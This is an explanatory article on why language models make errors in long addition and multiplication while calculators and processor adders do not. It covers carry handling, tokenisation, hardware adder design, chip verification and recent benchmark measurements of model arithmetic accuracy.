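# Why neural networks make arithmetic mistakes that calculators do not, and what this says about learned and programmed computation

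## What does it take to compute a sum exactly, and what does a language model do instead?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that learn to continue text. They have won medals at international mathematics competitions and helped researchers prove new lemmas, but they still make mistakes in long addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several leading models pairs of numbers to add, and every model working without a code tool lost accuracy as the numbers grew longer. Newer models do better: the strongest of the ten comparison models in *Sketchpad* (2026) got 217 of 220 long problems right. A pocket calculator correctly adds any numbers that fit within its display,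 because its circuits follow the same fixed steps for every input.

### The school method

To add 478 and 356 (the operands) on paper, a pupil lines up the ones, tens and hundreds in columns and adds each column, starting from the right. When a column's total exceeds 9, the pupil writes only its last digit and adds the remaining digit, the carry, to the next column.

| Column | Operand digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
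|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 + 6 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 + 5 | 1 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The answer is 834. With two operands the carry is never more than 1, since the largest possible column total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. The method therefore needs only correct alignment, the sums of single digits, and memory for one carry. The Department for Education's *Mathematics guidance* (2020) for primary schools in England sets the same requirements. Pupils should know the single-digit sums by heart before they start column addition, line up digits of the same place value, and work from right to left. At this stage they should manage numbers of up to three digits, but the method works for numbers of any length, given enough time and paper.

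Addition is easier when the answer is produced from the lowest digit up. Each digit then depends only on the two operand digits in its column and the carry from the column before, as *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) points out. But people write numbers starting with the leading digit, and language models normally do too. This makes addition harder because a small change in the ones column can change every digit of the answer. For example, 478 + 321 = 799, but 478 + 322 = 800. Anyone writing the answer from the left has to work out the ones column before writing the first digit. In general, according to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), finding the first digit requires following a carry through all the columns.

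The difficulty comes from columns like the middle one here, 7 + 2, whose digits add up to 9. Such a column passes on whatever carry reaches it, so its own digits don't determine whether the next column receives a 1. Ten of the hundred possible digit pairs add up to 9, so these columns are common in long numbers. A related case is the close carry, a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is exactly 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues put these at about a fifth of all columns in random sums. Working from the right removes the difficulty, because the answer digit already written shows whether there was a carry. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains that if a column's operand digits add up to 9 and its answer digit is 0, a carry came in and was passed on, and if the answer digit is 9, there was no carry.

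Multiplication uses the same pieces, but many more of them. For 47 × 86, the pupil multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other, which gives four partial products: 7 × 6 = 42, 4 × 6 = 24, 7 × 8 = 56 and 4 × 8 = 32. With place value included, these become 42, 240, 560 and 3,200, which add up to 4,042. On paper, the pupil usually merges them into two rows, 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3,760, and adds the rows.

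Long multiplication is harder than adding two numbers because carries can be larger than 1 and the work grows with the square of the number of digits. In 86 × 47, the ones column holds 42, so the pupil writes 2 and carries 4. The tens column holds 24 + 56 + 4 = 84, so the pupil writes 4 and carries 8. The hundreds column holds 32 + 8 = 40, which completes 4,042. Two 20-digit numbers have 400 partial products, and up to 20 of them can fall in one column. Even for 74,829 × 6,153, the step-by-step procedure in *Sketchpad* takes 56 steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong.

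### Why a close answer counts as wrong

Researchers normally score arithmetic by exact match, counting an answer as correct only if every digit is right. Bie and colleagues applied this rule about as leniently as possible. Their program removed commas, searched the reply for the run of digits closest to the true sum, and accepted the reply only if that run matched the sum exactly. If the true sum was 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" passed, while "1 234" failed because of the space. *The Confidence Shortcut* uses a stricter test, in which operands have up to 32 digits and all 33 digits of the answer must be correct, including leading zeros.

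*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports exact match alongside two softer scores, the overlap in digits and the difference in length between the model's answer and the correct one. The softer scores help identify the kind of mistake a model makes, but they are poor measures of whether it can add. The numbers 799 and 800 share no digits and differ by 1, while 834 and 934 match in two of three places and differ by 100. A bank balance with one wrong digit may be off by a penny or by a million pounds, and any later calculation that uses it will be off too.

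Under exact match, a model that gets nearly every digit right can also fail most long sums. If a model gets each digit right 99 percent of the time, and we make the simplifying assumption that errors at different digits are independent, it will get a 33-digit answer entirely right only about 72 percent of the time, and a 100-digit answer about 37 percent of the time.

### From text to the next token

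The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words or, in numbers, one or more digits. The model does not start by arranging the digits in columns. When asked for 478 + 356, it goes through roughly the following steps.

Software cuts the question into tokens and replaces each with its index in a fixed vocabulary. A number token's index is unrelated to the number's size. Each index then selects an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers set during training. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, alternate with feed-forward layers, which transform the list at each position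 separately.

Attention has a precise definition, which Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, set out in full. The network multiplies the list at each position by three matrices of weights to get a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it compares the query at *i* with the key at every position *j*:

score(*i*, *j*) = query(*i*) · key(*j*) / √*d*

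Here *d* is the length of the key. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. The new list at *i* is the average of all the values, weighted by those shares. When the model adds 478 and 356, attention could bring the 8 and the 6 together.

Softmax shares never reach exactly 0 or 1. If the right position scores 10 and nine others score 0, the right one gets 99.96 percent of the attention. With 999 others it gets about 95.7 percent, and the values at irrelevant positions make up the rest of the result. Training can raise the winning score, which reduces their share but never to zero. Hampe and colleagues mostly use an idealised "hard" attention in their proofs, in which a single highest-scoring position gets the whole share and the network copies its value exactly.

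The feed-forward layer is simpler. It multiplies the list at one position by a matrix of weights and adds constants, sets every negative result to zero, and then multiplies and adds once more. After the last layer, the network compares the final list with every token in the vocabulary, and the best match gets the highest probability. The software usually writes that token, but depending on a setting called temperature, it sometimes writes a slightly less probable one. The same sum can therefore get different answers on different runs. The software appends the token to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the reply.

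A language model produces one token per forward pass, which is one run through its layers. If the answer, 834, is a single token in the model's vocabulary, all the carrying has to happen within one pass. If each digit is its own token, the first pass has to produce the 8 before any other digit of the answer has been written. Each pass uses the same number of layers whether the sum has three digits or three hundred.

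### Written rules and fitted behaviour

Language models have too many weights for anyone to choose individually. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, and its training used more than 15 trillion tokens of text. In the main stage of training, the network predicts each next token in a passage, and gradient descent then changes every weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Later stages train the model on instructions and responses. One of them, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, often in mathematics, and shifts the weights towards whatever produced correct answers.

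A programmer can make a machine add by writing down the column rule in a few lines of code. A short argument shows that the rule works even for numbers nobody has tried, because if the carry into a column is right, then the digit written there and the carry into the next column are right too, and so on up the columns. There is no such argument for weights learned by gradient descent, which adjusts them only to make the right tokens more probable on the training examples, where sums are mixed in with other text. Weights that implement the column rule would achieve this, but so would a mix of memorised facts and rough estimates that happens to cover those examples.

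### Representable, learnable, reliably executed

People who disagree about whether neural networks "can do arithmetic" are often answering different questions. A function is representable if some setting of a network's weights computes it, and learnable if training finds such a setting. Even a trained model that has learned something close to the right procedure may not carry it out reliably.

There is little dispute that neural networks can represent exact arithmetic. Bie and colleagues note that modern architectures can generally solve basic arithmetic exactly, and that addition is a standard example in the theory of transformers. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) likewise starts from an ideal model that makes no errors. The paper's conditions for such a model are unlimited numerical precision inside the network and as many intermediate tokens as the model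 needs. Real models have limited precision and can write only a limited number of tokens.

Training a network to compute something exactly is harder than showing that suitable weights exist. Hampe and colleagues give the example of parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Theorists have constructed a transformer that computes parity, but training has so far succeeded only with carefully designed curricula. As in a long carry, changing one distant symbol can change the answer. The researchers' own task, looking up an entry in a list of pairs, shows a smaller gap between theory and training. When each pair shares one position, a network with internal lists of only four numbers can do the task in theory, but the networks they trained needed longer lists. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites the same difficulty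 for graph algorithms, where gradient descent struggles to find weights that provably exist.

Researchers have different explanations for the arithmetic mistakes of trained models. Bie and colleagues conclude that current models have not found a reliable implementation of addition and rely on error-prone strategies instead. Raju and Netrapalli attribute more of the mistakes to execution. They suppose that a real model's weights differ slightly from the ideal ones, so each use of attention introduces a small error. These errors build up over the length of the text, and the model produces a wrong token once they cross a threshold. They tested the resulting formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, including some where the prompt spelled out the algorithm, and failed completely in one. They also found some evidence that models use inconsistent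 algorithms for arithmetic, so both explanations may be partly right. An overall error rate can't distinguish them, because a flawed method and a sound method carried out with noise can fail equally often.

Reliability is also hard to establish. *Sketchpad* points out that accuracy measured on a sample is only an estimate for inputs outside it, and that a wrong sum looks just like a right one. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, so nobody can test them all. Even a perfect score on 220 random problems would be compatible with a true error rate of just over 1 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

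### At once, after written steps, or with a tool

A model's accuracy depends heavily on what it is allowed to do before it answers, so results mean little unless we know the condition. Researchers use three such conditions.

A model answers at once when the digits of the answer are the first thing it writes. Bie and colleagues aimed for short replies by ending each question with "Write just the answer." This doesn't guarantee an immediate answer, because many recent models produce intermediate text before their visible reply regardless of the instructions. Turning the model's reasoning setting down or off is more reliable.

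A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, which is called chain of thought or a scratchpad. Every token it writes goes back into its input, so it can start with the ones column, write down the carry and read it again later. It can't do this in a single forward pass. Jurafsky and Martin note that training now teaches models to produce such steps by default. The steps can improve accuracy greatly. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 14.2 percent of multiplications right to 15 significant digits with minimal reasoning and 97.8 percent with maximal reasoning.

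In tool use, the model writes a request to outside software, such as a calculator or a short Python program. The software computes the result and returns it as text, which the model copies into its reply. The arithmetic is exact, but the network still has to decide to make the request and copy the result correctly. Bie and colleagues saw Gemini 2.5 Pro, running with code execution, sometimes fail at each step.

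## Why do calculators and processors almost never get a digit wrong?

When a language model passes a sum to a calculator or a Python program, the addition is done by an adder, a circuit that carries out the column method from school with electrical signals. People built adding machines out of wheels and levers for three centuries before they built electronic ones, and much of their ingenuity went into carrying from one column to the next. People who calculated by hand also made mistakes in carrying. In 1832, a comparison with unpublished French tables revealed 19 errors in printed tables that sailors used to find their position. Eighteen were carrying errors. In 11 of them someone had forgotten to carry, and in the other 7 someone had carried when there was nothing to carry.

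### Wheels that carry

In the adding machine that Blaise Pascal began work on in 1642, each digit has its own wheel, and when a wheel turns from 9 to 0 the next wheel has to move one step. Pascal put a small weighted lever between each pair of wheels. As a wheel turns from 4 to 9 it lifts the lever, and as it passes to 0 the lever drops and pushes the next wheel forward. If the wheels pushed each other directly, a carry through a long row of 9s would mean turning them all at once, and the force needed would grow with the length of the number. Because the falling weight moves the next wheel, Pascal could say that a machine with 10,000 wheels would work as well as one with two. Clearing the machine also tests the hardest case, because the user sets every wheel to its highest digit and adds 1, which sends a carry through all of them.

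Two centuries later the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed Difference Engine No. 2, a machine that prints mathematical tables and works on 31-digit numbers. It adds in two phases, as Swade (1996) explains in *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2*. In the first phase all 31 digits add at the same time, and any wheel that passes 9 trips a lever. In the second, a set of arms sweeps past the levers one after another, starting from the lowest digit. Wherever a lever has tripped, the arm moves the next wheel up by one. If that wheel stood at 9, it turns to 0 and trips its own lever just before the next arm arrives, so a carry can run through the whole column.

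Babbage found this too slow for the Analytical Engine, his design for a general-purpose programmable computer. In *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), he recalled 20 or 30 plans for carrying one digit after another before he gave up on the principle and devised a mechanism that made all the carries at once. An addition would then take nine units of time for the digits and one for the carries, however long the numbers were. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Engines*, Babbage built only partial assemblies of his machines. Electronic engineers later faced the same delay and also solved it by working out the carries in advance.

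### Adding with gates

Electronic adders work in binary, where each digit, or bit, is 0 or 1 and each column is worth twice the one to its right. They are built from full adders, each of which handles one column. A full adder takes one bit from each number and the carry from the column to the right, and produces a sum bit and a carry. Its three input bits have only eight possible combinations.

| A | B | Carry in | Total | Sum bit | Carry out |
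|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The sum bit is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and the carry is 1 when at least two of them are. Engineers build this from gates, small groups of transistors whose output depends on their inputs in a fixed way. An AND gate outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. In formulas:

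sum = A xor B xor carry in

carry out = (A and B) or (carry in and (A xor B))

Lecture slides from the University of Washington show a full adder that needs only five gates, because the formulas for the sum and the carry both use A xor B and the circuit computes it once.

To add longer numbers, the designer connects the carry output of each full adder to the carry input of the next. Here is 6 + 3, or 0110 + 0011, starting from the right:

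| Column | A | B | Carry in | Sum bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 1001, which is 9. Engineers call this a ripple-carry adder, and like Babbage's sweeping arms, it is slowed by passing carries from column to column. The worst case for four bits is 1111 + 0001, where the carry passes through every column. A gate's output takes a moment to settle, and each column adds about two of these gate delays. By the University of Washington figures, a 16-bit ripple-carry adder takes about 32 gate delays.

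### Working out the carries early

A faster design, carry lookahead, uses the fact that each column can affect a carry in only three ways, which have standard names (Abraham, 2020, *Design of Adders*). A column with two 1s *generates* a carry, whether or not one comes in. A column with a single 1 *propagates* a carry, sending one out only if one comes in. A column with two 0s *kills* any incoming carry. In decimal, a column generates a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, propagates one if they add up to 9, and kills one if they add up to 8 or less.

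All the columns can work out their type at the same moment, since the type depends only on the column's own two digits. Write G for "generates" (A and B) and P for "propagates" (A xor B), and number the columns from 0 on the right. The carry into column 1 is then

C₁ = G₀ or (P₀ and C₀)

Substituting this into the same formula for the next column, and again for the one after, gives

C₂ = G₁ or (P₁ and G₀) or (P₁ and P₀ and C₀)

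C₃ = G₂ or (P₂ and G₁) or (P₂ and P₁ and G₀) or (P₂ and P₁ and P₀ and C₀)

A column receives a carry if some lower column creates one and every column in between passes it on. In 6 + 3, column 1 creates a carry and column 2 passes it on, so C₃ is 1. The circuit computes C₃ directly from the operands, without waiting for C₁ and C₂.

The formulas grow with each column, and the formula for the carry out of a 32-bit adder has 33 terms. Sinclair, in *Carry Lookahead*, points out that real gates can't take that many inputs. Designers therefore treat a block of columns as one column. A pair of neighbouring columns generates a carry if the upper one does, or if the lower one generates a carry and the upper one propagates it. The pair propagates a carry if both columns do. Pairs combine into fours by the same rule, fours into eights, and so on, so five rounds cover 32 columns and six cover 64. Sinclair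 estimates about 10 gate delays for 32 bits, against roughly 64 for the ripple-carry version.

Carry lookahead also makes the leading digit available almost as soon as the others, and a language model writing a sum from left to right needs that digit first. But this works in the circuit only because its designer added another round of lookahead for each doubling of the numbers' length, whereas a trained language model has a fixed number of layers.

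### Why small errors don't add up

Chips represent 0 and 1 with voltages that are never exact, because heat, neighbouring wires and small differences between transistors all disturb them. An adder can contain hundreds of gates, and a long calculation uses an adder millions of times, so these disturbances could cause errors if they accumulated.

Calculators and processors almost never get a digit wrong because engineers hold a gate's output to a stricter standard than its input. Suppose each gate must output at most 0.1 volts for a 0 and at least 0.9 volts for a 1, but treats any input up to 0.3 volts as a 0 and any input of at least 0.7 volts as a 1. If a 1 leaves the first gate at 0.9 volts and loses 0.15 volts on the way to the second, it arrives at 0.75 volts and still counts as a 1, so the second gate outputs at least 0.9 volts again. The same loss can occur before each of a thousand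 gates without accumulating. Engineers call the 0.2-volt gap between the output and input limits the noise margin. An analogue circuit passes on whatever voltage it receives, so an error of a thousandth of a volt per stage, always in the same direction, would add up to a whole volt over a thousand stages, enough to turn a 0 into a 1.

Slides from an MIT (2023) course compare analogue and digital systems in symbols. A signal V goes through two stages, *f* and *g*, and picks up noise ε₁ before the first and ε₂ before the second. An analogue system ends with g(f(V + ε₁) + ε₂), while a digital one ends with g(f(V)), as if there had been no noise. Digital systems can do this because transistors amplify. A gate's output barely changes while its input stays near either end of the range, and swings quickly from one end to the other when the input crosses the middle.

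Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2 corrects small errors mechanically. After each movement, long wedges drop between the teeth of the number wheels and push any wheel that is slightly out of place back to a whole digit. If a wheel is so far out that a tooth blocks the wedge, the engine jams, which alerts the operator. Swade remarks in *Automatic Computation* that Babbage did not assume that machines were infallible and relied on safeguards of this kind. Electronic gates restore the signal much more often, but they usually don't stop when an error is too large to correct. If the noise exceeds the margin, the next gate outputs a clean but wrong bit, and every later gate preserves it.

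Nobody designs comparable fixed levels into the lists of numbers that pass between a language model's layers, so small errors there could accumulate, as Raju and Netrapalli suppose.

### Checking before anyone relies on it

An engineer can test a full adder completely, since it has only eight cases. An 8-bit adder with a carry input has 2¹⁷, or 131,072, cases, which is still easy. A 32-bit adder has 2⁶⁵ cases, which would take more than a thousand years to test at a billion per second.

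The table of eight cases is enough, though, if we add a short proof. Every row of it satisfies

Aᵢ + Bᵢ + Cᵢ = Sᵢ + 2Cᵢ₊₁

where *i* is the column, Cᵢ the carry in and Cᵢ₊₁ the carry out. Multiply each column's equation by its place value, 2ⁱ, and add up all *n* columns. Each carry between columns now appears once on the left and once on the right, with the same weight, and cancels. This leaves

A + B + C₀ = S + 2ⁿCₙ

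So the sum bits, together with the final carry, are exactly right for every pair of numbers and every length.

Real processors are more complicated, and designers can make mistakes when turning the algebra into a layout of gates. Chip companies therefore use formal verification, in which software proves that a description of the circuit matches a mathematical specification for all inputs. They relied mostly on testing until the mid-1990s, when a chip error cost Intel a lot of money.

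In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, noticed that a computer with Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions slightly wrong. The Pentium used a method like long division, but took each digit of the quotient from a lookup table built into the chip, and a few entries were missing. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. *Byte* magazine estimated that about one random division in 9 billion was inaccurate. At that rate, a test of a billion random divisions would have only about a one in ten chance of finding the fault.

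Most users would never have noticed the bug, and people still disagree about how serious it was. But Intel's first response drew heavy criticism, and in December 1994 it offered to replace the chips, at a cost of $475 million. The bug had a lasting effect on how companies check their designs. Soon afterwards, researchers working with Intel's competitor AMD used a theorem-proving program called ACL2 to prove that division on AMD's K5 processor was correct. Intel later made formal proof its main way of checking the arithmetic units in its Core i7 processors.

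### Numbers that don't fit

The proof above also shows where an adder stops being exact. An *n*-bit adder outputs *n* sum bits, so its output leaves out the last carry, worth 2ⁿ. With 8 bits, 200 + 100 comes out as 44, which is 300 − 256. Engineers call this overflow. The processor records the lost carry, but a program has to check for it, and many don't. The largest 64-bit whole number is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so 20-digit operands may be too long. Python avoids this by splitting long integers into pieces and carrying between them, which makes its whole-number sums exact up to the limits of memory.

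Fractions cause a different problem. Computers usually store them in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation that keeps a fixed number of significant digits (53 binary digits in the common 64-bit format). One tenth has no finite binary expansion, just as one third has no finite decimal one, so the machine stores the nearest available value, which is a little more than 0.1. The stored 0.2 is also slightly too large, and adding the two gives 0.30000000000000004 in most programming languages. Large whole numbers can lose digits too. In this format, 9,007,199,254,740,992 + 1 gives 9,007,199,254,740,992.

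These results are wrong as decimal arithmetic but not random. The floating-point standard requires the processor to return the exact result rounded to the nearest number it can store, so every correct chip gives the same answer and programmers can work out how large the error may be. The error can still be large. In the 1980s the mathematician Siegfried Rump constructed a formula that gave the wrong sign in single, double and extended precision, even though the three results appeared to agree.

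Language models run on processors that calculate in this way, often with 16 bits or fewer per number. Rounding therefore affects every layer, but it isn't the main reason a model gets 478 + 356 wrong. During a forward pass, the chip does billions of multiplications and additions and rounds nearly all of them as the standard prescribes, but they are operations on weights and internal values, and none of them is the sum the user asked for.

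### Chips that miscalculate silently

A processor with a flawless design can still have a physical flaw. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few processor cores per several thousand machines that occasionally calculated wrongly despite passing the factory's tests. The paper called these cores "mercurial". Their errors often caused no crash or error message, a problem engineers call silent data corruption.

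More recent counts put the rate at about one chip in a thousand. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, found between 318 and 1,857 such chips per million on 11 of Google's computing platforms. They consider this a lower bound because their tests miss some. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices in its own data centres, compared with a historical rate of one per million devices for bits flipped by effects such as cosmic rays.

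Even defective chips are right nearly all the time. In tests of processors known to be faulty, Mitra and colleagues measured a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. A chip that does a billion operations a second would do about four million billion in that time. Some chips are much worse than the median.

Manufacturing defects are hard to find because the errors they cause come and go. A design error like the Pentium's affects every copy of the chip and makes the same division go wrong each time. With a manufacturing defect, the same instruction can give different answers for the same inputs, depending on what the chip was doing just before. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses these differing answers to find defective chips. It rewrites ordinary programs so that they execute instructions twice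 and compare the results. The researchers ran it on more than 3,000 Google servers, most of them only suspected of being defective, and it identified 100 as defective. Its checks found 39 percent more defective servers than the programs' own checks of their final output. When the researchers ran the failing instruction on its own, the error appeared on only one of the 100.

Graphics processors, the chips that train most language models, have the same problem. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 faulty processors from the clusters of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Standard stress tests had missed more than 60 percent of the defective devices the company encountered. When the researchers replayed the training step that had triggered the alert, some chips failed every time and others only once in about 100 million attempts. They attribute many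 of the faults to wear, since 40 percent appeared around a year after installation. Mitra and colleagues, who had a much larger fleet, attribute faults to defects that factory tests miss or that emerge early in a chip's life, and don't expect ordinary ageing to be the cause. Both explanations may be right, because training keeps graphics processors under unusually heavy load, but 23 chips are too few to tell.

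Proving a design correct can't rule out a flaw in an individual chip, so companies also have to keep testing the chips they have installed. Meta runs checks across its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. The Pentium's flaw was in its design. Its transistors worked properly, but the table used in its division method had missing entries. Hardware is exact when a fixed algorithm is correct for every number that fits, the gates restore the signal at each step, and engineers have checked both the design and the chip.

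## How often do current models get arithmetic wrong?

An adder that works as designed gets every sum right, as long as the numbers fit. A language model's error rate depends on the model, the length of the numbers, and whether it writes out its steps before answering. Bie and colleagues at Google published detailed measurements for addition in February 2026. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, as well as a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the error rates are somewhat out of date, but the kinds of error are still informative.

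### Sums of up to 100 digits

For each length from 1 to 100 digits, the researchers generated 100 sums of two random numbers of that length, for a total of 10,000 per model. The prompt asked for just the answer, though some models may have done hidden reasoning first. Several other wordings did not significantly improve the results.

Every model without code execution became much less accurate as the numbers grew longer. At 20 digits, most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, but all were much less accurate than a calculator, especially beyond about 50 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better because it usually wrote a short Python program. It still made a few mistakes when it skipped the program or miscopied the result.

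Accuracy didn't fall smoothly, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones. Some of this is chance. With 100 sums at each length, a model whose true accuracy is 50 percent will usually score between 40 and 60 percent. But chance doesn't explain why GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its software splits numbers into three-digit tokens from the left, so a 30-digit number fills ten tokens exactly, while a 31-digit number leaves one digit over.

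Scoring that gives partial credit for close answers can make addition look solved. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, models did excellently on addition whether or not they reasoned at length first, but the test used this kind of scoring. A long sum with one wrong digit near the end can still get most of the credit, while exact-match scoring would give it none.

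### Shifted operands and wrong carries

Bie and colleagues then compared each wrong answer with the answers that particular kinds of error would produce. Two kinds, misaligned operands and close-carry errors, account for most of the wrong answers.

In a misalignment error, the model's answer matches what a pupil would get after writing one number in the wrong columns. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, more than eight times the correct answer. The researchers counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits of the answer matched a sum with one operand shifted by up to ten places. They didn't require the whole answer to match because models tend to make further mistakes in the later digits. A random wrong answer would pass this test only about 0.002 percent of the time.

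Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models most often shifted it by one. This fits how the models split up numbers, since the Claude and GPT models use tokens of up to three digits and the Gemini and Gemma models use one token per digit.

In a close-carry error, the model gets a carry wrong when a column totals 9 or 10. In 254 + 315 = 569, the ones column totals 9, so nothing carries. A model that carries anyway writes 7 in the tens place and answers 570 or 579. In 254 + 316 = 570, the ones column totals 10, and a model that misses the carry writes 6 in the tens place. To find these errors, the researchers looked at the first wrong digit from the left in each wrong answer. They counted a close-carry error if that digit was 1 too high and the column to its right totalled 9, or 1 too low and that column totalled 10. A column can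 produce a 9 in the answer without being borderline, as in 199 + 199 = 398, where the tens column totals 19, well above the 10 needed to carry.

The share of mistakes that fit one of these two types varies widely:

| Model | Share of its mistakes that are misalignment or close-carry errors |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
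| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |

These figures are shares of each model's mistakes, so a model with a high figure may still have made few. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close-carry errors, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 1.5 times as long as the correct sum and sometimes ran to thousands of digits. The remaining errors fit no category.

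Across all the models, about 18,000 wrong answers fitted at least one of the two types, and only 543 fitted both. The types differ in edit distance, the number of single-digit changes needed to turn the wrong answer into the right one. For sums of 40 to 80 digits, most models' mistakes fell into two clusters. Close-carry errors mostly needed few changes, while many misalignments needed a large number, because a shift affects nearly every column. A user could spot a badly misaligned sum by checking its rough size, but would have to redo the sum to find a wrong carry in the middle.

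*The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives further evidence that carries cause errors. It tested a model on adding three numbers, where the digits in a column sum to between 0 and 27 before any carry. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read this sum from the model's internal values, was usually right, even though the model had answered half of the test cases wrong. In most errors, then, the model had added the column's digits correctly but got the carry wrong. A minority of errors came from the column sum itself.

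### A coin flip at every close carry

Bie and colleagues propose a simple formula for close-carry errors. Suppose that a model always writes the correct digit except at close carries, and that at each close carry it goes wrong with probability *p*, regardless of what happened at the others. The chance of getting through a sum with *n* close carries is then

accuracy = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that gets 1 percent of close carries wrong (*p* = 0.01) would get a sum with 15 of them (*n* = 15) right with probability 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 75-digit sum typically has 15 and a 20-digit sum has four. The same model would get 96 percent of sums with four close carries right. If *p* rises to 0.05, accuracy at 15 close carries drops to 46 percent.

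To test the formula, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and left out those where the model made another kind of error. For each model they chose the value of *p* that reproduced its overall error rate, so matching that rate is not evidence for the formula. But the formula also predicts where the first mistake should fall. If the errors are independent, the chance that a model gets the first *i* close carries right and the next one wrong is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. With *p* = 0.05, that is 5 percent at the first close carry, 4.75 percent at the second and about 4.5 percent at the third.

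The real mistakes often followed this pattern closely, and Gemma 3 27B's fitted best. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, which is consistent with their generally higher accuracy on the lowest digits. Long sums seem hard for these models mainly because they contain more borderline columns. The formula doesn't cover misalignment, so it predicts Claude Opus 4.1's overall accuracy better than GPT-5's.

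Raju and Netrapalli found that a similar formula fitted their results badly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning switched on, and usually asked 200 questions at each length. Accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer. If each output digit had the same independent chance of being wrong, accuracy would fall by a constant factor with every extra digit. Instead, it seemed to stay near 100 percent for short inputs and then decline more gradually. Raju and Netrapalli think errors at different digits are correlated because the same slightly wrong weights process every digit.

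The two results don't strictly conflict. Bie and colleagues looked only at close carries in sums that all had 15 of them, while Raju and Netrapalli looked at how total accuracy changes with length. The rival formula failed completely on ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where accuracy varied erratically with length. It worked once the prompt made the model follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, so Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Gemini 2.5 Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. All three models were worse at adding binary numbers than decimal ones, even though binary columns are simpler.

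### Multiplication before 2026

Multiplication has always been harder for models than addition. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested transformers on multiplication and other tasks, and concluded that they struggle to combine many simple steps into one computation. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, tested OpenAI's models on multiplying longer and longer numbers. He reported in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit numbers, while the newer o1, which reasons at length before it answers, struggled beyond nine digits.

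In an informal test from May 2025, accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer. Anand, in *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, gave about 50 models seven multiplication problems of increasing size. The share of models that answered correctly was 96 percent for 12 × 12, 66 percent for 1,234 × 5,678, 24 percent for 123,456 × 789,012, and zero for 987,654,321 × 123,456,789.

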